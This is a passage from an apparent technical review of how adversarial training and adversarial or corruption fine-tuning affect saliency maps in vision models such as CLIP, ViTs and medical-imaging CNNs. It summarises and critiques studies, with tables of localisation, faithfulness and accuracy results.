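| L∞ budget, 0.05 | 2.12 | 0.620 | 84.1 |
| L∞ budget, 0.10 | 1.97 | 0.655 | 78.9 |
| Group penalty, 0.10 | 2.57 | 0.501 | 86.8 |
| Group penalty, 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.527 | 83.8 |
| Elastic net, 0.01 and 0.05 | 3.24 | 0.574 | 87.7 |

With the L∞ budget, the maps became sparser as training became stronger, but DiffROAR was highest at the weakest setting, so sparser maps are not necessarily more faithful. At a budget of 0.10, DiffROAR was hardly better than with ordinary training, and accuracy had fallen by 10 points. The pattern resembles the peak at intermediate strength that Srinivas and colleagues found, but it conflicts with the steady rise in DiffROAR that Shah and colleagues reported. The two studies used different networks and attacks,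 and Gong and colleagues' results in the table come from single-step attacks. All their DiffROAR scores are also within about 3 points of each other, so the order of the settings could be partly due to chance.

Mild adversarial training did not reduce accuracy in this experiment. Tsipras and colleagues found that it can improve accuracy when training images are scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits, but the benefit disappeared with more data.

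Gong and colleagues also trained pairs of networks from different random starts, exchanging a tenth of the training data. Adversarial training made the maps within each pair more alike, which addresses the poor repeatability that Arun and colleagues found on chest X-rays.

In another experiment, training penalised gradients outside the areas that bird experts had looked at. The overlap between the top 5% of the map and the experts' gaze rose from 33.4% to 50.6%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. After such training, agreement with experts is no longer an independent check on the model. A network can still depend on an area where its gradient is close to zero, as happens with saturation. The penalty could therefore hide reliance on the background without removing it.

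### When the label depends on several objects

In the experiment with two blocks, a single object determined the class. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) tests whether adversarial training also helps when the rule is more complicated. Its images contain up to three white objects on a black background: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. Under a simple rule, one object, such as the large box, determines the class. Under one of the complex rules, the small box determines the class if the large box is present, and the letter determines it otherwise.

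They tested each network on images that differed in only one object to check that it had learned its rule. To score a map, they selected as many of its highest-scored pixels as the relevant objects contained, then divided the area where these pixels and the objects overlapped by the total area they covered together. Under simple rules, adversarial training improved this score for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. All the methods they tested still did worse under complex rules than under simple ones, with or without adversarial training.

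When the letter determines the class, it does so because the large box is absent, so a gradient can correctly be high in the empty space where a box would change the answer. The test counts this as an error because its target omits the box's absence. This does not explain every failure, because many maps also highlighted objects that had no effect on the class. For ordinary networks, Integrated Gradients marked nearly every object in the example images regardless of the rule, so a user could not have told from the maps which rule the network followed.

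### Similar maps from different networks

Adversarial training also makes maps from different architectures more alike. In *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) trained three CNNs (an 18-layer ResNet variant, ResNet-34 and GoogLeNet) on three sets of photographs. They trained each network in two ordinary and two adversarial ways (FGSM and PGD), then correlated the maps from six saliency methods.

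The maps depended more on the training than on the architecture. Networks with different architectures had strongly correlated maps when they were adversarially trained with the same attack, while the maps of an ordinary and an adversarially trained network were weakly correlated even when the architecture was the same. This applies mainly to adversarial training, since the maps of ordinary networks agreed less with each other. Grad-CAM was an exception in the comparison of architectures.

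Santos and colleagues use a linear model to explain the agreement. In this model, robustness at an image depends on how closely the gradient aligns with that image, so they infer that two equally robust models should have similar maps. However, for the image (1, 0, 0), the gradients (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) give the same robustness but highlight different pixels. The inference holds only if the two models are equally robust at every possible image, and similar average accuracy under attack does not show that they are. Alternatively, the maps may agree because robust gradients follow the edges in the photograph, which are the same for every network.

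Santos and colleagues also outlined the object by hand in 1,200 photographs and compared the average attribution inside and outside the outline. The ratio of inside to outside was higher after PGD training for every method except Guided Backpropagation. This suggests that robust networks rely more on the object, but they acknowledge that it appears to conflict with an earlier study by Moayeri and colleagues, which found that adversarial training made networks relatively more sensitive to the background. Santos and colleagues point out that the earlier study gave no estimates of uncertainty. The conflict matters to anyone hoping that adversarial training will remove shortcuts, because a map that concentrates on the object is reassuring only if the network also relies on the object.

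### Model size after adversarial training

If adversarial training makes different networks produce similar maps, model size might matter less afterwards. The three networks Santos and colleagues used cover too narrow a range of sizes to test this, and none is a transformer.

*On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (2022) suggests instead that adversarial training could reverse the effect of size. The study compared maps for chest X-rays, magnified images of skin and scans of the retina. With ordinary training, the maps of a small CNN called CBR-LargeT looked more concentrated on the relevant regions than those of ResNet-50. With adversarial training, ResNet-50's maps looked more concentrated than those of the much smaller ResNet-8.

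These comparisons rest on example images, and the two use different small networks. ResNet-8 might also have had less focused maps than ResNet-50 with ordinary training, in which case there was no reversal. Adversarial training plausibly favours larger networks, because the network must fit the worst allowed perturbation of each image, and a small one may lack the capacity. The examples also do not show what either network used to classify the images.

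Testing for an interaction between network size and adversarial training requires training the same small and large networks both normally and adversarially, each from several random starts. Suppose adversarial training raised the small network's localisation score from 0.10 to 0.14 and the large one's from 0.08 to 0.18. The interaction would be the difference between the gains of 0.04 and 0.10, which is 0.06. Its uncertainty would combine the variation between runs in all four groups, so detecting it would take more training runs than comparing two sizes under one kind of training.

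## Adversarial fine-tuning of pretrained models

Adversarial fine-tuning briefly continues training a pretrained model on perturbed images. Few developers can afford to retrain a large model from scratch, and adversarial training would make that several times more expensive. Fine-tuning needs far fewer images, and the model keeps much of what it learned from its original data. The new saliency maps apply to the fine-tuned model, so a developer who relies on them must also deploy its weights.

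### Worst-case perturbations and ordinary corruptions

Researchers use "adversarial fine-tuning" for two different procedures that train a model on altered images. The first uses the model's own gradient to search for the small change to each image that most increases the model's error. The second applies the same kinds of changes, such as blur or random noise, regardless of the model. Here, "adversarial fine-tuning" means the first procedure and "corruption fine-tuning" means the second.

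Adversarial training penalizes many small gradients much more strongly than training on random noise of the same size. Suppose an output has a gradient of 0.001 with respect to each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image. An attacker who can change every value by 0.01 can raise the output by 0.01 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 1.5. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically changes the output by 0.01 × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.004, because most of the small effects cancel. Blur changes each image in a single predetermined way, so a model can become robust to it and still have large gradients in almost every other direction.

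### Fine-tuning CLIP without captions

In *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP using worst-case perturbations. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture and a caption into vectors of length 1, called embeddings. The dot product of the two embeddings, called their similarity, measures how well the picture and caption match. To classify an image, a user writes a prompt for each class and picks the class whose prompt is most similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on those classes. A saliency map for CLIP uses the gradient of the image's similarity to one prompt instead of the gradient of a logit.

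The researchers fine-tuned only the image encoder, with this objective:

min over θ of the average over images of [max over δ of ½‖average over z of f_θ(x + z + δ) − I_x‖² − h(δ)]

I_x is the original encoder's embedding of the clean image x, and it stays fixed. The encoder being trained, f_θ, receives x with a little random noise z and a worst-case change δ added. The squared distance measures how far the resulting embedding is from I_x. The last term, h(δ), is infinite if δ changes any pixel by more than ε, and otherwise equals (η/2ε)‖δ‖², a penalty that grows with the size of δ. The search for δ maximises the squared distance minus this penalty, and the weight update then reduces the distance.

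The objective does not use captions. For any text embedding T of length 1 and any two image embeddings a and b, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |T·a − T·b| ≤ ‖a − b‖. If an image's embedding moves by at most 0.1, its similarity to any prompt also changes by at most 0.1. Developers can therefore fine-tune on images alone and keep the original text encoder.

The small noise z gives the search for δ a direction to follow. Without it, the distance and its gradient are both zero when the model has its original weights and the image is clean.

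If the encoder is approximately linear near the image, the objective acts like a penalty on the gradient of the similarity. Like the sum of absolute values that an L∞ budget produces, which it closely approximates, this penalty favours sparse maps, but it is smooth near zero. Gong and colleagues prove that the linear version gives the worst-case change to within a relative error of 5/(2μσ²), where σ is the noise level and μ equals η/ε for this choice of h. With their settings of ε = 4/255 and η = σ = 1/255, the bound is about 650,000, which is too large to guarantee anything useful, so the support for the method is experimental.

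### Maps before and after

The main experiments used CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, which the researchers fine-tuned for two epochs on ImageNet with ten attack steps per update. This took 34 hours on two graphics cards. They scored the saliency maps against pixel masks for 12,419 photographs. Grad-ECLIP, the last method in the table, is a gradient-based method designed for CLIP.

| Method | Peak on object, before (%) | Peak on object, after (%) | Mass on object, before (%) | Mass on object, after (%) |
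|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 25.8 | 71.2 | 31.3 | 54.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 51.0 | 74.0 | 43.7 | 63.8 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 86.6 | 87.4 | 60.5 | 62.8 |

The paper gives no chance level, but its other scores allow an estimate. Before fine-tuning, masks made from the plain gradient maps had an overlap of only 2% with the objects, yet they labelled 65.5% of pixels correctly. A nearly empty mask gets only the background right, so the objects probably fill about a third of the average image. If so, the plain gradient was no better than an uninformative map before fine-tuning and well above chance afterwards.

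Grad-ECLIP maps of the original CLIP peaked on the object more often than Grad-CAM maps of the fine-tuned CLIP, and had almost as much of their mass there. Someone who only wants better localisation from CLIP could get most of the benefit by changing the saliency method instead of fine-tuning the model.

The improvement also depended on how the classifier used the encoder. With a linear classifier trained on the image embeddings, the plain gradient's peak score still rose from 27.8% to 65.8%, but Grad-CAM's rose only from 33.3% to 33.6%.

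Fine-tuning made Grad-CAM maps much more stable. When noise with a standard deviation of 9/255 was added, the similarity (SSIM) between the maps before and after the noise was 71% for the original encoder and 99% for the fine-tuned one. The evidence on faithfulness comes from ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, in which accuracy fell faster when the fine-tuned model's maps were used to choose which pixels to remove. This held on a subset of ImageNet and on two datasets not used in the fine-tuning, one of birds and one of general objects. But ROAR favours compact maps, and the fine-tuning was meant to make the maps less scattered.

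Results were weaker for a larger encoder, ViT-L/14, fine-tuned without captions on the COCO photograph collection. The plain gradient's peak fell on the object in 28.9% of images and 31.9% of its mass lay there, about the chance level. Grad-CAM did better, at 60.4% and 59.0%. The weaker results could be due to the size of the encoder or the change of dataset. Gong and colleagues remark that gradient maps become harder to understand as the network grows, but they base this on a few example images from a ResNet-50, a ViT-B and a ViT-L.

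### Neurons that detect concepts

In the paper's opening figure, the number of "concept detectors" in the image encoder rises from 42 to 159. The figure does not specify the model, but the paper's default is ViT-B/16 with ε = 4/255. A concept detector is a neuron that responds to one thing people can name, such as cats. To find them, the researchers recorded each neuron's activation on a large set of labelled images. They used a pretrained CLIP model to measure how well each image matched each of 20,000 common English words, and assigned each neuron the word whose pattern of matches was most similar to its activations.

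This rule gives every neuron a best word, so a count of 42 must depend on some further cutoff, and a different cutoff could change the size of the increase. The full distribution of alignment scores is better evidence, and it also shifted upwards for ResNet-50, ViT-B and ViT-L. Alignment improved as the attack budget increased to 4/255 and then levelled off, but neither result tests the saliency maps.

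### Transfer to other models

Gong and colleagues also applied the method to a ViT classifier trained on ImageNet, to MONET, a ViT-L/14 model for skin images, and to GLoRIA, a ResNet-50 model for chest X-rays. The evidence consists of example images, in which the maps became sparser for all three models, and more so for the transformers than for the CNN.

The researchers then put the fine-tuned encoder into LLaVA, a system that answers questions about pictures by feeding CLIP's output to a language model. They asked it to name the object in 144 photographs and scored its attention maps, which are not gradient maps. The share of maps whose peak fell on the object rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, or from 8 photographs to 11. The share of attention on the object rose from 19.7% to 21.8%. For each photograph they kept the best score among the words of the answer, which inflates even these low figures.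 They call this a preliminary exploration and note that a few background patches often dominate a ViT's attention maps, with or without fine-tuning.

### The cost in accuracy

The accuracy figures come from the larger ViT-L/14, fine-tuned on ImageNet. All are percentages.

| Training budget ε | ImageNet | Average of 13 other datasets | Satellite images only | Average of the 13 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
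| None (original CLIP) | 74.9 | 73.0 | 62.7 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 75.9 | 70.1 | 31.6 | 7.1 |
| 2/255 | 74.6 | 67.1 | 24.7 | 21.5 |
| 4/255 | 70.9 | 61.0 | 18.6 | 33.1 |

The attack in the last column could change each pixel by 4/255. At the weakest training budget, accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, and average accuracy on the other datasets fell by only 2.8 points. But most of that fall came from the satellite image dataset, where accuracy halved. A developer should therefore check accuracy on the kind of images the model will be used for and not rely on the average, especially if those images look unlike the photographs used for fine-tuning.

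Gong and colleagues present a perturbation budget of 1/255 as a good compromise. They support the claim that saliency maps improve at that budget only with example images, while the scores in the first table come from a budget of 4/255 and a smaller encoder.

A small user study suggests that fine-tuning may have a practical benefit. Twenty participants saw a photograph with four Grad-CAM maps, each for a different unnamed class, and chose the one they thought belonged to the correct class. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When CLIP had classified the photograph correctly, participants chose correctly 73% of the time with the original model's maps and 74% with the fine-tuned model's. When CLIP was wrong, their success rate rose from 40% to 65%. Each percentage comes from only five photographs, and participants often picked the sparsest map. The result also shows that a map for the correct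 class can look convincing when the model has predicted a different one.

### Fine-tuning on blur and noise

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 classifier, already trained on ImageNet, on corrupted images. They made six versions, three on Gaussian blur and three on Gaussian noise, each at a different severity. They trained each version on 10,000 corrupted images for up to ten epochs and tested it on 1,000 new images.

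The original model classified 64.9% of blurred images correctly, and the versions trained on increasingly strong blur reached 72.5%, 74.4% and 75.3%. With 1,000 test images, the gain over the original is clear, but the gap between the last two is too small to rank them. Training on noise also improved accuracy on noisy images. Each kind of training made little or no difference to accuracy on the other kind of corrupted image, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

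Gao and colleagues used the logit lens, which feeds the class token from an intermediate layer straight to the final classification layer, to see how predictions developed inside the network. The fine-tuned models reached the correct class at an earlier layer than the original model did, and the difference was clearer for blur than for noise. The comparison included only images that a model classified correctly at some layer, so the set of images could differ between models. The classification layer was trained on tokens from the network's last layer before it, so a wrong prediction from an earlier layer does not prove that the network lacks the information at that point.

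Fine-tuning also changed how evenly the model spread its attention. The researchers measured this with entropy, −Σ A log A, where A is the weight given to each token and a higher value means more even attention. Fine-tuning on blur changed the gap in entropy between clean and blurred images, while fine-tuning on noise changed it mainly in layers 2 to 5. The researchers suggest that training on blur helps the model focus on specific patches. However, they interpret a positive gap first as more spread-out attention on the blurred image and later as more concentrated attention, so the direction of the change is uncertain.

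There was also no comparison model fine-tuned on clean images, and ordinary fine-tuning can also change attention. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the late layers of a CLIP ViT-B/32 spread their attention more widely in seven of eight training set-ups with satellite images and in none of eight with pet photographs.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input. An encoder produces the list and a decoder reconstructs the original activations from it. In its basic form, training minimises

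‖a − Dec(Enc(a))‖² + λ × Σ|Enc(a)|

where a is the activation vector. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features. Gao and colleagues trained such networks on the output of the ViT's second-to-last layer, with 32 times as many features as the layer has values. They then compared the features of each clean image with those of its blurred copy, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

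The distribution of similarities was nearly identical for the original model and the one trained on the strongest blur. The researchers conclude that the gain in accuracy may not come from fundamental changes in what the model represents. Their measurement supports only the narrower claim that blur changes the features of both models by about the same amount. Suppose the original model's features are (1, 0) for a clean image and (0.6, 0.8) for the blurred one. If the fine-tuned model's features are (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), the cosine similarity is 0.6 in both models, even though fine-tuning has swapped the two coordinates. Comparing the two models' features on the same clean image would test the broader claim.

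### Comparing the two kinds of fine-tuning

Gao and colleagues did not measure gradient maps, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the improvement in CLIP's maps. The perturbations also differ, and only a worst-case search directly penalises the many small gradients that make a map speckled. CLIP matches pictures to text, whereas Gao and colleagues' ViT has a fixed list of classes. CLIP also received more training, with two passes over more than a million ImageNet photographs, compared with at most ten over 10,000 for the ViT.

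Both results could hold for the same model. Its features can respond to blur as they did before fine-tuning while their gradients become much smoother, because a gradient describes the response to tiny changes in every direction and blur is one large change.

A direct comparison would fine-tune ViTs of at least three sizes, from one family and with the same pretraining data, on four versions of the same photographs: clean, blurred, noisy and adversarially perturbed. Fine-tuning on the clean photographs would separate the effect of the perturbations from that of further training. A fair test of size would need several runs of every combination. The researchers would score the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps of all the models for localisation, faithfulness and stability. Applying the logit lens and a sparse autoencoder to the same models would show whether changes inside the network accompany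 changes in the maps.

If the penalty on small gradients explains the improvement, training on worst-case perturbations should improve the plain gradient most, training on noise a little, and training on blur hardly at all. Researchers would compare the gain over the clean version across the three sizes to learn whether size matters. Strong attacks reduce accuracy more at some sizes than at others, so researchers should test several attack budgets and compare models that have lost equal amounts of accuracy. Most of the compute would go to the larger models. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, two epochs took 68 GPU-hours for ViT-B/16 and 377 for ViT-L/14, so five runs of the larger model at a single attack budget would take almost 1,900.

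### Fractures and skin lesions

In medicine, a developer can also start from a model that someone else has trained adversarially on photographs. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) took five such networks and one ordinary network, froze all but the last layer, and trained that layer on 9,246 X-rays to detect fractures. The training did not include worst-case perturbations of the X-rays.

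Saliency maps can stay cleaner after this procedure because it doesn't change the gradients of the frozen features. If the frozen part produces features fₖ(x) and the new layer gives them weights wₖ, the gradient of the logit is Σₖ wₖ × ∇fₖ(x). Training the last layer changes only the weights, so the map is a new weighted sum of gradients that the network already had.

Orthopaedic surgeons marked the fracture on 69 X-rays, and the researchers measured what percentage of the marked points fell among the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency scores. An uninformative map would cover 5% of the points. The plain gradient covered 10% on the ordinary network and 17% to 33% on the adversarially trained ones. Integrated Gradients covered 4% on the ordinary network and 10% to 29% on the adversarially trained ones.

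All five robust networks scored higher than the ordinary one, but the networks also differed in architecture, and the ordinary one was less accurate (93.5%, against 97.6% to 99.2%). The robust network with the best plain gradient score ranked only fourth of the five in accuracy under attack. Maps from robust networks also tend to follow edges, and a fracture is an edge in the bone, so some of the extra coverage could occur even if the network doesn't rely on the fracture.

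An older experiment reversed the order of training. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on 2,400 skin images of melanomas, moles and benign growths, then froze the early layers and fine-tuned the later ones in the ordinary way, with a very low learning rate. Fine-tuning roughly the last half of the network raised accuracy by 3%, though it remained below that of an ordinarily trained network, and the saliency maps looked less noisy than before. The researchers conjecture that the early layers keep extracting robust features, which the later layers learn to combine more accurately.

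The researchers judged the maps by eye, and some maps still highlighted hairs or dark areas of the image. Maps also changed when only the random seed changed. They suggest that each image may have its own best attack budget, the one that gives the clearest map. In a clinic, this would mean choosing a model for each patient by how its map looks, so the map could not be used to check the diagnosis.

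### Chest X-ray maps after full fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning can change a saliency map without changing the diagnosis. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *When Fine-Tuning Changes the Evidence*, compared maps from three pretrained CNNs at two stages of training on five classes of chest X-rays. They trained only the last layer in the first stage and the whole network in the second. Their position paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026), gives detailed scores for what appears to be the same experiment, using only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

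The table compares each network's maps before and after full fine-tuning, using overlap (shared area divided by combined area) and correlation. LayerCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each position by its own gradient instead of the average gradient over the grid.

| Network | LayerCAM, overlap | LayerCAM, correlation | Grad-CAM++, overlap | Grad-CAM++, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
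| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |

Measured by overlap, the network with the most stable maps is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM but DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the saliency method.

The choice of measure matters just as much. For both methods, ranking the networks by correlation reverses their order by overlap. A likely reason is the size of the highlighted area. Two unrelated maps that each highlight a share p of the image have an expected overlap of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.33 when p is 0.5 and 0.67 when p is 0.8. A network with broad maps can therefore score well on overlap even if the maps' pattern has changed completely.

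InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM is also largely due to how the researchers averaged the scores. They weighted the classes so that tuberculosis counted for more than half of the result, although it made up only 4% of the test images. Without this weighting, the gap between InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019. Each network was trained only once, so the differences could be due to chance rather than architecture. The three networks are also too similar in size to show whether size has an effect.

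Saliency maps can also change when a model keeps adapting after deployment. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) found that one test-time adaptation method, applied to a ResNet-50, made highlighted regions split, shift or expand on the same tissue image. It also warns that stable maps do not guarantee safe adaptation.

When a saliency map changes after adversarial fine-tuning, the old and new maps could each be accurate for their own network. One test is to delete the image region that only the new map highlights and measure how much the class logit drops in each network. If fine-tuning has changed the evidence the network uses, the logit should drop more in the fine-tuned network. If it drops equally little in both, the new highlight is probably an artefact of the saliency method.
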